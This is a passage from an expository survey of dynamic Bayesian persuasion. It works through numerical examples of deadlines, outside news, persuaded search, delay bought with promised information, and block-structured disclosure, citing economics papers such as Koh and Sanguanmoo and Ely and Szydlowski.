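The better plan for the lawyer depends on two effects. The firm's threshold falls as the deadline nears, because less information remains to wait for, so she can persuade the firm when it is less sure of her. Bizzotto and colleagues call this the deadline effect. But if she waits until the last year, news will arrive first, and favourable news may push the firm's belief past even the threshold she faced at the start. Because of this overshooting effect, the firm would promote fewer bad lawyers than if she had persuaded it straight away.

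With perfect good news, the overshooting effect always dominates, and the lawyer is aggressive in year 1. Suppose again that γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, with two years. The threshold in year 1 is now 0.58, so persuading at once works with probability 0.517. If she reveals nothing in year 1, the firm waits. With probability 0.15 it sees a triumph and promotes her, but its belief then rises to 1, far above what she needed. Otherwise its belief falls to 0.176, and her best test in year 2 succeeds with probability 0.353. Her overall chance of promotion is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.353 = 0.45, so she loses by waiting even before discounting.

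The general proof has the same form. If the lawyer waited, the firm's final beliefs would be spread over 0, next year's threshold and 1, which is more informative than a distribution over 0 and today's threshold. The lawyer wants the firm to learn only as much as it needs to promote her, so she does not wait.

Perfect bad news is different because each quiet year raises the belief only part of the way. With good news and three years, the threshold in the example falls gradually, from 0.63 to 0.58 to 0.5. With bad news it stays at 0.69 until the final year, then drops to 0.5. Suppose the firm is indifferent between promoting her now and waiting one more year. If it waits and sees no blunder, its belief rises and it promotes her next year. If it sees a blunder, it knows that she is bad. Either way it has no use for later news, so the threshold depends only on the next piece of news, which is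 equally informative in every year before the last.

The main theorem follows from this pattern. With perfect bad news, the lawyer is aggressive in year 1 if and only if T exceeds a limit that depends on γ and δ. A later deadline delays the reward for holding out, an easier standard in the last year, without increasing it, and more news arrives in the meantime. For the conservative plan to be best at any deadline, both sides must be patient enough and γ must lie in an intermediate range. If γ is small, the threshold hardly rises above 1/2, so there is little to wait for. If γ is close to 1, the news leaves too little doubt for the lawyer to exploit.

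In the numerical case, the limit is two years. If the firm has three, a lawyer who keeps it waiting gets at most 0.403, against 0.433 from persuading at once, so she persuades at once and the firm decides in year 1. The later deadline therefore brings the decision forward, since with two years the firm waits until year 2 with probability 0.74. The extension also raises the firm's payoff from 1 to 1.167. With no deadline, the threshold never drops, so the lawyer again persuades at once. In Orlov and colleagues' recall model, by contrast, waiting can be efficient, because the decision depends partly on a publicly observed state about which the company cannot produce information.

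The choice between the plans does not depend on equal discounting. The lawyer is aggressive if either party alone is impatient enough, because an impatient lawyer will not wait for an easier standard and an impatient firm will not wait for news. Charging her for each new test gives her another reason to finish early, but the theorem has the same form with different cutoffs. Both regimes also remain if news arrives in ever smaller and more frequent pieces, provided it is informative enough.

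### Who gains from better news

More outside news can leave the receiver worse off when there is also a sender, because the amount of news affects how much she reveals. If he relied on outside news alone, more of it could only help him, since he could ignore what he did not need. The table shows the two-year case with perfect bad news as γ rises, with the prior fixed at 0.3 and δ at 0.9.

| γ | Threshold in year 1 | Lawyer's plan | Lawyer's payoff | Firm's payoff | Chance of a mistaken promotion |
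|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | Aggressive | 0.600 | 1.000 | 30% |
| 0.38 | 0.63 | Aggressive | 0.475 | 1.125 | 18% |
| 0.39 | 0.64 | Conservative | 0.473 | 1.000 | 23% |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | Conservative | 0.466 | 1.000 | 22% |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | Conservative | 0.416 | 1.044 | 15% |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | Aggressive | 0.370 | 1.230 | 7% |

The lawyer switches plans between γ = 0.38 and γ = 0.39, and the firm loses its entire gain and makes more mistakes. She accepts delay only if a higher chance of promotion makes up for it. She already makes sure that the firm promotes every good lawyer, so the extra promotions must go to bad ones. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that such a drop always occurs at some γ if both sides are patient enough. As long as the sender does not change plans, better news and later deadlines never hurt the receiver.

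The conservative plan also reduces the total payoff through delay. In this example, the firm's and the lawyer's payoffs add up to 1.6 whenever the firm decides in year 1 and promotes every good lawyer, since a mistaken promotion only moves 1 from the firm to the lawyer. At γ = 0.5 they add up to 1.466, with the other 0.134 lost to delay. More generally, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that neither side could do better without the other doing worse, exactly when the sender is aggressive at the start.

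The sender's payoff falls with each row of the table, but this does not hold in general. Bizzotto and Vigier (2020), in *Can a Better Informed Listener be Easier to Persuade?*, show that better news can help the sender when no single piece of news is conclusive. Their receiver has the jury's payoffs and must decide on one of three dates. A report that is correct with probability (1 + γ)/2 arrives between consecutive dates.

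Suppose the prior is 0.3 and δ = 0.89. If each report is right 70% of the time, the sender would be aggressive on date 2 and her test then would benefit the receiver. He foresees this, so he waits on date 1 unless his belief reaches 0.70. If each report is right 70.5% of the time, she would be conservative on date 2 and her test would not benefit him, so his threshold on date 1 falls to 0.65. Her payoff rises from 0.431 to 0.458, and his falls from 0.869 to 0.842. He would be better off refusing the more accurate reports, even though they are free.

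The sender causes part of this problem herself, because the receiver is waiting for her next test as well as for the news. If she could promise on date 1 to reveal nothing later, she would prefer the slightly worse reports. Bizzotto and Vigier note that their result needs at least two pieces of news and fails if the news is conclusive. With perfect bad news, the sender's later tests never affect the threshold, and with perfect good news, she never makes the switch that would lower it. Better news therefore helps her only by solving a self-control problem, and it still directly makes persuasion harder.

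### When the receiver can keep searching

Sometimes the receiver waits because a better option may come along. *Persuaded Search* (Mekonnen, Murra-Anton and Pakzad-Hurson, 2025) models an employer who meets one job candidate per period and cannot go back to an earlier one. The employer cannot observe a candidate's quality, but can buy a test from a seller who chooses its design and price each period. The seller does not care whom the employer hires. She earns money only while the search continues, so she benefits when the employer has a high hiring standard and keeps rejecting candidates.

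Suppose each candidate's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. Without tests, the employer hires the first candidate, for an expected payoff of 0.5. It would turn down a candidate only if it expected his quality to be below 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With a free and perfect test for every candidate, it would hire the first one whose quality is at least 0.627, for an expected payoff of 0.696.

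In equilibrium, the seller can offer a test that passes candidates above 0.627 and fails the rest. The employer would hire a candidate whose quality it knew to be 0.55, but a candidate who fails could be anywhere from 0 to 0.627, with an average of 0.31, so the employer moves on. This reverses the prosecutor's strategy by grouping acceptable candidates with worse ones so that the receiver rejects them all. The seller charges 0.086 per test, which is the most the employer will pay. The employer's expected payoff is 0.5, the same as without tests, and the seller collects the remaining 0.196 over the course of the search.

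Mekonnen and colleagues prove that this holds for any continuous distribution of quality if search is worthwhile. The employer searches exactly as long as it would if information were free and perfect, but the seller takes the whole gain. She can commit only to the current period's test and price, but she would do no better with a long-term contract.

The model then adds a free public signal about each candidate, such as a CV. The employer's payoff becomes what it could get using the CVs alone, so free information can help it but never makes it worse off in expectation. The law firm had no such guarantee, because its gain at low γ came from the lawyer's own test and disappeared when she changed plans. The employer has no such gain to lose, because the test seller never leaves it with more than free information provides.

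Free information can still lower both the quality of the person hired and the seller's payoff. Suppose a CV shows only whether the candidate's quality is between 0.5 and 0.6. The employer would have hired the first candidate with or without CVs, so CVs alone leave its payoff at 0.5. But when a CV places a candidate in this range, no test can bring the employer's estimate below 0.45, and it hires the candidate immediately. The average search falls from 2.7 candidates to 2.1, the average quality of the person hired from 0.81 to 0.75, and the seller's payoff from 0.196 to 0.182. Mekonnen and colleagues connect this possibility with a 2018 study by Hoffman and co-authors, in which firms that used CVs alongside tests hired less productive workers than firms that used tests alone.

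Both senders lose because the receiver has a source of information that they did not design. The lawyer wants the firm to stop, but news makes it reluctant to do so, whereas a favourable CV makes the employer stop when the seller wants it to continue.

The sender may lose nothing if other senders design what the receiver would find by continuing to search. In *Persuasion Produces the (Diamond) Paradox*, Whitmeyer (2020) considers many shops that each set a price and choose how much visitors learn about their fit with the product. Visitors see neither the price nor the information until they arrive, and each visit after the first costs them something. The title refers to Peter Diamond's result that even a tiny search cost can let competing shops charge the monopoly price.

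In Whitmeyer's example, a product's value to a visitor is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the price is 1/4, and another visit costs 1/32. If all the shops reveal the true value, a visitor buys only when it is at least 3/4, which happens a quarter of the time. But one shop can instead give the same favourable result for every value between 1/2 and 1. The average value after that result is 3/4, just enough to make the visitor buy, so the shop's sales double. Every shop has this kind of incentive whenever visitors are searching, so in any symmetric equilibrium where they visit at all, they buy from the first shop and get no surplus. Being able to leave doesn't help them because the next shop would treat them no better.

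Such an option regains its value if some buyers search for free. Boleslavsky and Krasteva (2025), in *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets*, model a market without prices in which some buyers visit every seller and others find each visit costly. Sellers must reveal some information to win the buyers who compare every product. They still blur values close to the point where the other buyers would stop searching, and in large markets they hide every value below it, so that these buyers take the first product they see. Disclosure remains incomplete even with very many sellers.

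Board and Lu (2018), in *Competitive Information Disclosure in Search Markets*, find that if sellers can see what a buyer already believes, there is an equilibrium in which they reveal only as much as a monopolist would. If buyers can keep their beliefs private, there is an equilibrium in which sellers reveal everything as search costs approach zero.

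## Buying delay with promised information

The lawyer wanted a decision, but outside news made the law firm wait. A sender with a time-increasing value wants the receiver to wait, because she earns more the longer he does. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention an online shop that earns advertising revenue while people browse and a commission when they buy, and a law firm that charges by the hour and also takes a fee for winning. Suppose such a sender controls all the information, can produce any evidence immediately, and can commit at the outset to a plan for revealing it.

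The sender cannot pay the receiver to wait, so she can only offer him information he does not yet have. Learning the truth is worth 0.3 to the jury. If each day of waiting lowers the jury's payoff by 0.1, the jury will wait for a promise to reveal the truth on day 3, but not on day 4. With the day 3 promise, the jury is indifferent between waiting and deciding now, and the tie again goes to the prosecutor.

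Koh and Sanguanmoo write φ(μ) for the value of learning the truth at belief μ. For the jury, φ(μ) is the smaller of μ and 1 − μ. The receiver's average wait cannot exceed φ(μ₀)/c, which is one day at a prior of 0.1, three days at 0.3 and five days at 0.5. A sender who wants to delay the decision therefore does best with a receiver who is very unsure.

A sender can get the receiver to wait by promising him information later, but she can't use such a promise to make him decide sooner. As Koh and colleagues point out, he can still go on waiting after she has told him something. She can therefore make a reward depend on his staying, but not on his leaving early. If she wants an early decision, she has to rely on what the evidence shows.

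### The conditional obedience constraint

A plan that looks worthwhile at the start can still fail partway through. Suppose the prosecutor has promised the truth on day 3, but on day 1 she issues an interim report that moves the jury's belief to 0.1 with probability 3/4 and to 0.9 with probability 1/4, which average to 0.3. In both cases, an immediate verdict would be right with probability 0.9. Waiting two more days would gain the jury 0.1 from learning the truth but lose it 0.2 from the delay, so it gives its verdict on day 1. If the prosecutor had said nothing on day 1, the jury's belief would have stayed at 0.3. Learning the truth would then have gained it 0.3, so it would have waited.

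The same reasoning works in general. Take any plan that the receiver is willing to follow, and fix a date t. After every history in which he is meant to continue, he must expect at least as much from continuing as from acting on his current belief:

E[U(μ_τ, τ) | history up to t] ≥ U(μₜ, t)

Now average over all the histories in which he is still waiting at t:

E[U(μ_τ, τ) | τ > t] ≥ E[U(μₜ, t) | τ > t] ≥ U(E[μₜ | τ > t], t)

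The right-hand inequality holds because U is convex in the belief, which means that a receiver who knows more when he acts does at least as well on average. Dropping the middle term leaves what Koh and colleagues use as the conditional obedience constraint:

E[U(μ_τ, τ) | τ > t] ≥ U(E[μₜ | τ > t], t), at every date t

Whenever a receiver is told to continue, he must expect at least as much from continuing as from acting on the average belief of everyone told to continue. The difference between these two expected payoffs is his interim surplus.

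Every plan that works meets this constraint. Conversely, the sender can carry out any joint distribution of stopping dates and final beliefs that averages to the prior and meets the constraint at every date. She says only "continue" until the date when she wants the receiver to stop, then gives him the evidence that takes him to his final belief. While he waits, his belief is exactly the average on the right-hand side of the constraint, so he would rather continue than stop. After he gets the evidence, he knows that nothing more will come, so he acts.

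The sender can therefore replace all her "continue" messages with a single one and still achieve every outcome she could before. Telling a waiting receiver anything more can only help him decide to leave. This assumes he trusts her promises. If he doesn't, interim reports become useful again.

Pooling also makes the problem far smaller. With two possible messages a day for ten days, the sender would have to check the receiver's incentives after as many as 1,023 histories, but with one "continue" message she has to check only ten. If there are finitely many beliefs, dates and actions, she can find the best plan with an ordinary linear program.

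### Ever less certain while waiting

The drug company that earns revenue until a recall does not care what the regulator believes when the recall comes. A sender like this can promise the whole truth in exchange for delay, because she loses nothing by revealing it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a reduction principle for this case. If the sender can achieve a distribution of stopping dates at all, she can achieve it with a plan in which the receiver learns the truth when he stops and, while he waits, his belief follows a path that is fixed in advance and never makes him more certain.

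Their proof changes an arbitrary plan in three steps, and none of the steps alters the dates on which the receiver stops:

- Wherever he would have stopped with some doubt left, the sender tells him the truth instead. Following the plan becomes more attractive to him.
- She pools the "continue" messages, so acting early becomes less attractive.
- If the remaining path would make him more certain for a while, she replaces that stretch with one that does not. The truth is then worth at least as much to him later in the wait as it was before.

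For example, suppose three of ten defendants are guilty. On day 1 the prosecutor reveals the truth about six, one guilty and five innocent. Two of the remaining four are guilty, so the jury's belief about each of them is 0.5. The truth is now worth 0.5, and the jury will wait five more days for it. If the prosecutor had chosen the six at random, the jury's belief about the other four would have stayed at 0.3, and it would have waited at most three more days.

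Bayes' rule limits how quickly the belief can move in this way. The prosecutor can only remove defendants from the undecided group, so neither the guilty nor the innocent members of the group can become more numerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this the boundary constraint:

P(τ > t + 1) · μₜ₊₁(θ) ≤ P(τ > t) · μₜ(θ), for each state θ

For instance, to bring the belief to 1/2 on day 1, she must resolve at least four cases that day, even if all four defendants are innocent.

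The jury's average wait in the example is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 days, the same as if it learned the truth about everyone on day 3. The prosecutor can use uncertainty to spread the dates out, but she can't use it to raise the average, because the jury must still be willing to start waiting. Whether she wants to do so depends on the curvature of her payoff in time.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that if the sender's payoff strictly increases with time, every plan that is best for her leaves the receiver with no more than he could get without any information. If the prosecutor promised the truth on day 2, the jury would expect 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is 0.1 more than it needs to be willing to wait. She could therefore postpone the truth to day 3, and the jury would still wait. It ends up with 0.7, as it did under the best static signal, although it learns far more.

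### The price of a day

A prosecutor who wants convictions as well as time must reveal information more sparingly. As before, the jury would not wait even a day for her best static signal. To make it wait until date T for a single signal, she must give it a surplus of cT before delay costs, which she can do only by making the signal more accurate.

At T = 0, the "convict" bin holds the three guilty defendants and three innocent ones. Removing one innocent defendant raises the share of correct verdicts by 0.1, which makes up for exactly one day of waiting by the jury. The conviction probability is therefore 0.6 − cT.

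| Date of the signal | Innocent defendants convicted, out of ten | Belief at conviction | Convictions | Jury's payoff before delay costs | Jury's payoff after delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 40% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 30% | 1 | 0.7 |

The signal for day 1 is more accurate than it would need to be if the jury had to act at once, but the extra accuracy makes waiting worthwhile for the jury. By day 3 the prosecutor has to reveal everything and has no more information to offer the jury for waiting a fourth day.

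No plan can buy time more cheaply than this, even one that spreads the evidence over many dates. Let q be the probability that the jury convicts an innocent defendant and r the probability that it acquits a guilty one. It is right with probability 1 − q − r, and it will follow the plan only if

1 − q − r − c·E[τ] ≥ 0.7

The probability of conviction is 0.3 + q − r. Substituting the largest q that the jury will accept gives

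P(conviction) ≤ 0.6 − 2r − c·E[τ] ≤ 0.6 − c·E[τ]

Each day of expected delay thus costs the prosecutor at least c in conviction probability.

Suppose the prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction plus k for each day the case lasts. Her payoff from a signal at date T is 0.6 + (k − c)T. If k is below c, each day of delay lowers her payoff, so she chooses T = 0 and gets the static benchmark. If k is above c, each day raises it, so she chooses T = 3. The table also includes a prosecutor whose gain from delay is concave, so each extra day adds less than the one before.

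| Prosecutor's gain from delay | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | Best date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a day | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0 |
| 0.2 a day | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 3 |
| 0.3 × √T | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.824 | 0.820 | 2 |

The concave gain rises by 0.3 on the first day, 0.124 on the second and 0.095 on the third. The prosecutor adds a day of delay only if it raises the gain by more than 0.1, so she stops at two days. By then she has given up two of her three wrongful convictions.

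How much the option to wait helps the prosecutor depends on what else she wants. If a conviction is worth w to her instead of 1, each day of waiting lowers her payoff by wc. A prosecutor who gains 0.2 a day then returns to the static signal once w exceeds 2.

The probability of conviction that the prosecutor gives up for each day of delay also depends on how much the jury minds its mistakes. Suppose the jury loses 1 when it convicts an innocent defendant, instead of getting 0. It then convicts only at a belief of 2/3 or more, and the static benchmark falls to 45%. But sparing an innocent defendant is now worth twice as much to the jury, so each day of delay lowers the probability of conviction by 5 percentage points instead of 10. At k = 0.08, the prosecutor would buy three days from this jury but none from the original one.

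With discounting, each day of delay lowers the conviction probability by more than the day before. A jury with a discount factor of 0.9 must expect a payoff of 0.7/0.9ᵀ from a signal at date T to wait for it, so the conviction probability falls from 60% with no delay to 52.2%, 43.6% and 34.0% at dates 1, 2 and 3, which are drops of 7.8, 8.6 and 9.6 percentage points. A prosecutor who earns 0.09 per day of delay and uses one signal on a fixed date now chooses T = 2, even though her gain from delay is linear.

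### Why persuasion and waiting do not mix

With evidence spread over several dates, the prosecutor might try to combine the two aims. She could reveal the truth about some defendants on one date, get others convicted at a belief of 1/2 on another, and keep the jury waiting on the rest. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that she never needs such a mixture if her payoff is a fixed gain from a conviction plus an increasing function of the date, with two states, two actions and a fixed delay cost. One of two simple plans is always best:

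- Pure attention capture: she ignores the verdict and uses whatever plan would be best if she cared only about time. The jury learns the truth whenever it stops, so it convicts 30% of defendants.
- One-shot persuasion: she says nothing until a fixed date T and then runs the best static signal that leaves the jury a surplus of at least cT.

The signals in the first table are examples of one-shot persuasion. At T = 3, such a signal reveals everything, so it is also a form of attention capture.

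This is because the jury gains nothing from convicting at a belief of 1/2, so the prospect of such a conviction does not encourage it to wait. Yet 1/2 is also the belief at which the jury would wait longest for the truth. A plan that ends some cases at 1/2 and continues others is therefore likely to end the wrong ones.

Koh and Sanguanmoo turn this into a proof by contradiction. They suppose that a mixture is optimal and show that the prosecutor can move its uncertain convictions earlier or later, moving other verdicts to compensate, without weakening the jury's incentive to wait. These moves must eventually lead to a date on which the jury convicts some defendants at a belief of 1/2 and keeps waiting on others whom it already thinks more likely guilty than not. The prosecutor can strictly raise her payoff by swapping the two, so that the jury convicts at the higher belief, where it is willing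 to convict anyway, and waits at 1/2, where the truth is worth more to it. The original mixture was therefore not optimal.

The earlier calculation shows that none of the three prosecutors in the table of payoffs can get a total payoff above 0.6 plus the average of their gain from delay minus cτ. A single signal on the best date reaches that limit, so the theorem isn't needed in these cases. It is more useful when the gain from delay accelerates, because the prosecutor may then prefer some very long waits that no fixed date could produce.

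### A task of unknown length

The jury in the trial gains only information by waiting, but in other settings the time itself is productive, and the sender can use that too. *Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) studies an agent working on a task that may be easy or hard, where a hard task differs only in taking longer. The principal knows which it is and decides what to tell him and when.

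Suppose a worker can submit his work whenever he likes and gets a reward of 1 if he has done enough. Each month of work lowers his payoff by 0.2. An easy task takes three months and a hard one takes seven, and only his manager knows which one he has. The task is easy with probability 0.3. The manager wants him to work for as long as possible.

If the worker knew the task was easy, he would do it for a net payoff of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If he knew it was hard, he would refuse, because doing it would give him 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. Telling him the truth at the outset therefore produces 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 months of work on average.

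The manager can do better by being vague. Suppose she can make only one disclosure, before the worker starts. He will never work for seven months without knowing that he is nearly done, so he either submits after three months or doesn't start. Three months of work is worthwhile for him only if the chance that the task is easy is at least 0.6. Her best signal raises his belief to 0.6 half the time and otherwise reveals that the task is hard. With this signal, he works 1.5 months on average, and sometimes spends three months on a hard task and fails.

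Ely and Szydlowski's solution uses two disclosures. The first makes the agent optimistic enough to start. If the task is hard, the principal tells him so only after he has done enough work to be willing to finish it, though he would never have started had he known.

In the example, if the task is hard, the manager tells the worker so at the start with probability 4/7. If she doesn't, his belief that it is easy rises to 1/2, and he starts. After two months she tells him whether it is easy or hard. If it is easy, he works one more month. If it is hard, he has five months left, which will cost him 1, the same as the reward, so he is just willing to finish. If she had told him after one month that it was hard, the remaining six months would have cost 1.2 and he would have quit.

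| Manager's plan | Chance that he starts | Average months of work | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth at the outset | 30% | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| Best single disclosure at the outset | 50% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Initial disclosure, then the truth after two months | 60% | 3.0 | 0 |

The promise of later disclosure affects whether the worker starts. At a belief of 1/2, he would not start without the promise, because submitting after three months would give him 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 on average. With the promise, he expects 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0. He loses 0.4 if the task is hard, but he avoids submitting unfinished work. The promise therefore gets him to start in more cases, and the months he has already worked then make the hard task worth finishing. He knows the whole plan from the beginning, and at two months he is right to ignore the 0.4 he has already lost.

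No plan can keep him working for more than three months on average. Let g and y be the probabilities that he completes an easy task and a hard one. His expected costs cannot exceed his expected reward, so E[τ] ≤ 5(g + y). The completed tasks alone take 3g + 7y months on average, so E[τ] ≥ 3g + 7y. These two bounds imply y ≤ g, and since g is at most 0.3, E[τ] is at most 5 × 0.6 = 3.

The manager in the example values every month equally. The best timetable may be different for a sender with more complicated time preferences. Chen and Liu (2026) find that the choice between gradual and one-shot disclosure depends on how the sender weighs a longer average wait against a riskier one.

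### Receivers who do not look ahead

If the sender delays a decision by promising future information, she should be unable to delay a receiver who will not benefit from that information. Suppose a new jury sits each day, and it gets nothing if it passes the case on. Today's jury has no use for tomorrow's evidence, however good, so it acquits for a payoff of 0.7. The prosecutor can no longer get even one day of delay, although the evidence and the prior are unchanged.

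*Optimal Dynamic Information Provision* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2014) analyses a repeated version of this situation. In each round an advisor decides how much to reveal about the market, and an investor then decides whether to make a short-run investment. The advisor earns a fee each time the investor invests. The state of the market changes over time, so there is always something new to learn. The paper assumes that the investor invests whenever his expected payoff in the current round is not negative, which fits investors who each stay for one round.

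The advisor must weigh a fee today against the advantage of knowing more than the investor tomorrow. Renault and colleagues study a greedy policy, which maximises the chance of investment in the current round and reveals no more than that requires. If the investor is already willing to invest, the advisor says nothing, because she can reveal tomorrow what she could reveal today. Renault and colleagues prove that with two states the greedy policy is optimal for any starting belief and any discount factor. With more states it is optimal in many cases, but they construct one in which it is not.

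The future matters little here, as an example with the jury's numbers illustrates. Suppose the investor gains 1 in a good market and loses 1 in a bad one, and the market is good 30% of the time. A good market stays good with probability 0.86, and a bad one turns good with probability 0.06. In the first round, the greedy advisor uses the prosecutor's signal, which moves the investor's belief that the market is good to 0 or 1/2, and the investor invests with probability 0.6. By the next round, a belief of 1/2 has drifted to 0.46 and a belief of 0 to 0.06. The advisor again moves the belief to 0 or 1/2, and the overall chance of investment is 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.6, the same as in the first round.

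The chance that the investor invests is also 0.6 in every later round. It cannot be higher, because his average belief is 0.3 and he invests only when his belief is at least 1/2, so the best dynamic plan is to repeat the static one. A longer-lived investor might accept a poor investment now in return for better advice later, and Renault and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated arrangements may then be possible.

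A sender can still delay a short-sighted receiver if the state changes, but she does it by hiding news instead of promising it. *Beeps* (Ely, 2017) models a principal who privately watches a changing process and sends messages to an agent, who acts each period on his current belief. In the leading example, a worker stops to check his email when he thinks a new one is likely enough to have arrived, and the principal wants him to keep working.

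Suppose emails arrive at random, once an hour on average, and the worker checks as soon as he thinks the chance that one is waiting exceeds 1/2. With no beep, he works for 42 minutes, by which time the chance has reached 1/2. If the computer beeps whenever an email arrives, he knows during any silence that none is waiting, and he works for an hour on average. Ely (2016), in an online appendix to the article, also analyzes a beep that sounds for only some emails, chosen at random. With these numbers, the best such beep sounds for about 79% of emails and keeps him working for 70 minutes on average.

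A beep that sounds 42 minutes late does much better. While the computer is silent, the worker can infer only that no email had arrived up to 42 minutes ago. The chance that one has arrived since then is 1/2, and it stays there until the beep. He therefore works until the beep, which takes 60 + 42 = 102 minutes on average. No other scheme can keep him working longer on average, because he works only while he believes the chance that an email is waiting is at most 1/2, and the late beep makes him as likely to be working at each moment as that limit allows.

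The worker pays no attention to the coming beep. He keeps working only because the present silence keeps his belief that an email has arrived low enough. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a receiver who chooses when to stop must consider both his current belief and the information still to come. In a variant that Koh and colleagues describe, the worker does look ahead. He can stop only once, and he gains only if an email has arrived by then. He may therefore keep working even when he thinks one has probably arrived, because waiting for the beep would keep him from stopping too early.

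## One late disclosure or many small ones

A sender who gains from delay can promise to reveal the truth on a fixed date or with some probability on each of many dates. Suppose the jury's prior is 1/2 and each day of waiting lowers its payoff by 0.1. Learning the truth raises its expected payoff by 0.5, so the jury will wait five days for it. The prosecutor could instead promise that on every day the jury is still waiting, it will learn the truth with probability 0.2. Waiting one more day then brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which equals the loss from waiting, so the jury is just willing to wait each day. The average wait is again five days.

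With a fixed delay cost, the jury is indifferent between the two plans, but the prosecutor usually is not. Suppose publicity from the case earns her one unit a day for the first five days and nothing after that, so her payoff is min(t, 5). She gets 5 from the fixed date and 3.36 from the random one, because she loses publicity if the case ends before day five and gains no more if it runs longer. If her payoff is t², she gets 25 from the fixed date and 45 from the random one, because the occasional very long case more than makes up for the short ones.

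Both of these prosecutors gain from delay, but they differ in their attitudes to time risk. A party is time-risk averse if she prefers a certain date to a gamble over dates with the same average, as she does when her payoff is concave in time. She is time-risk loving if she prefers the gamble, as she does when her payoff is convex.

### Blocks of silence

A time-risk-loving prosecutor would like to spread the dates out as far as possible. She might reveal the truth on day 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise on day 41, which also averages five days and would give her 169 if her payoff is t². But if the jury heard nothing on day 1, it would give its verdict then, because it would face another 40 days of waiting for information worth only five. The conditional obedience constraint, under which the jury must be willing to continue at every date, limits how far she can spread the dates.

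Koh and Sanguanmoo work out which gambles satisfy this constraint. They define a block structure, which divides time into blocks during which the sender is silent. At the end of each block the receiver may learn the truth, and if he does not, he is indifferent between stopping and continuing. The only possible exceptions are the last one or two dates, when the sender reveals whatever is left. For the jury with a prior of 1/2, the chance of learning the truth at the end of a block of L days must be L/5, because the jury loses 0.1 × L by waiting and learning the truth is worth 0.5.

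Their theorem covers decisions with two states and two actions, and larger problems in which the receiver starts at a belief where learning the truth is worth most to him. The block structures are the extreme points of the set of stopping-date distributions that the sender can achieve with a given average, meaning the ones that are not mixtures of two others in the set. The sender's expected payoff is linear in the distribution, so at least one block structure is always best for her. She therefore only has to choose where the blocks begin and end.

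The table compares four block structures for the same jury, each lasting five days on average. The last column is for a prosecutor whose payoff is 1 if the case lasts at least ten days and 0 otherwise.

| When the jury learns the truth | Payoff min(t, 5) | Payoff t² | Payoff 1 from day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On day 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| With probability 0.4 every second day | 3.56 | 40 | 0.130 |
| With probability 0.2 every day | 3.36 | 45 | 0.134 |
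| With probability 0.2 a day for five days, otherwise on day 10 | 3.36 | 38.4 | 0.328 |

If the sender's payoff is concave, one disclosure on a fixed date is best. By Jensen's inequality, her expected payoff cannot exceed her payoff from the average date, and the receiver will not wait longer than five days on average.

If the prosecutor's payoff is convex, the shortest possible blocks are best. Suppose the jury would learn the truth on day 5, and she instead discloses it on day 4 with probability 0.8 and on day 9 otherwise. The mean of the disclosure date t is still 5, but the mean of t² rises from 25 to 29. The chance of early disclosure makes the jury more willing to start waiting, which lets the prosecutor keep some cases going much longer. She can repeat this change until every block lasts one day.

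The prosecutor in the last column has an S-shaped payoff, which rises faster and faster up to some point and then levels off. Marketing researchers use such curves for advertising that has little effect until people have seen enough of it, and adds little once they have seen a lot. The best plan for an S-shaped payoff starts with a constant daily chance of disclosure and ends with one long silence, after which disclosure is certain. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the blocks to advertisements that a viewer cannot skip. At the end of each one, the viewer either gets the content or sees another advertisement, and the time already spent no longer affects the viewer's choice.

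At the usual prior of 0.3, a prosecutor with payoff t² gets 9 by revealing the truth on day 3. She does better by resolving six of ten cases on day 1, as in the earlier example, which brings the jury's belief about the others to 1/2. She then reveals the truth about each remaining case with probability 0.2 a day. Cases still take three days on average, but her payoff rises to 23.

The receiver's attitude to delay also matters if his delay cost is not linear in time. Suppose the total cost of waiting t days is 0.02t². The jury with a prior of 1/2 will still wait until day 5 for the truth, since 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. But no plan can raise the expected value of t² above 25, so a prosecutor with payoff t² gains nothing from spreading out the dates. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their results to such costs by measuring time in units of the receiver's cost instead of days. The relevant curvature is then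 that of the sender's payoff as a function of this cost.

### Relative patience

Discounting makes a receiver time-risk loving because each further day of delay reduces his payoff by the same proportion, and so by a smaller amount than the day before. In *Getting the Agent to Wait*, Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024) study a sender who wants to hold the receiver's attention for as long as possible when both may discount the future.

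Suppose the jury with a prior of 1/2 discounts at a rate of 0.1 a day, with no other delay cost. It will wait for the truth on date T if e^(−0.1T) is at least 1/2, so T can be at most 6.9 days. If the truth instead arrives at a constant rate λ, waiting is worth λ/(λ + 0.1) to the jury. This equals 1/2 when λ = 0.1, which gives an average wait of ten days, about three days longer than the longest wait the jury will accept with a fixed date.

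A sender who also discounts puts less value on those late days. The next table gives her payoff if she earns one unit a day while the jury waits.

| Sender's discount rate | Truth on day 6.9 | Truth at rate 0.1 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.93 | 10.00 |
| 0.05 | 5.86 | 6.67 |
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 3.33 |

The two plans give the sender the same payoff when her discount rate equals the jury's. She does better with gradual disclosure if she is more patient than the jury, and with one disclosure if she is less patient. In the second row, she prefers the random date even though her payoff is concave in time. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result for concave payoffs does not apply there because it assumes a fixed delay cost, whereas this jury's payoff is even more curved than hers.

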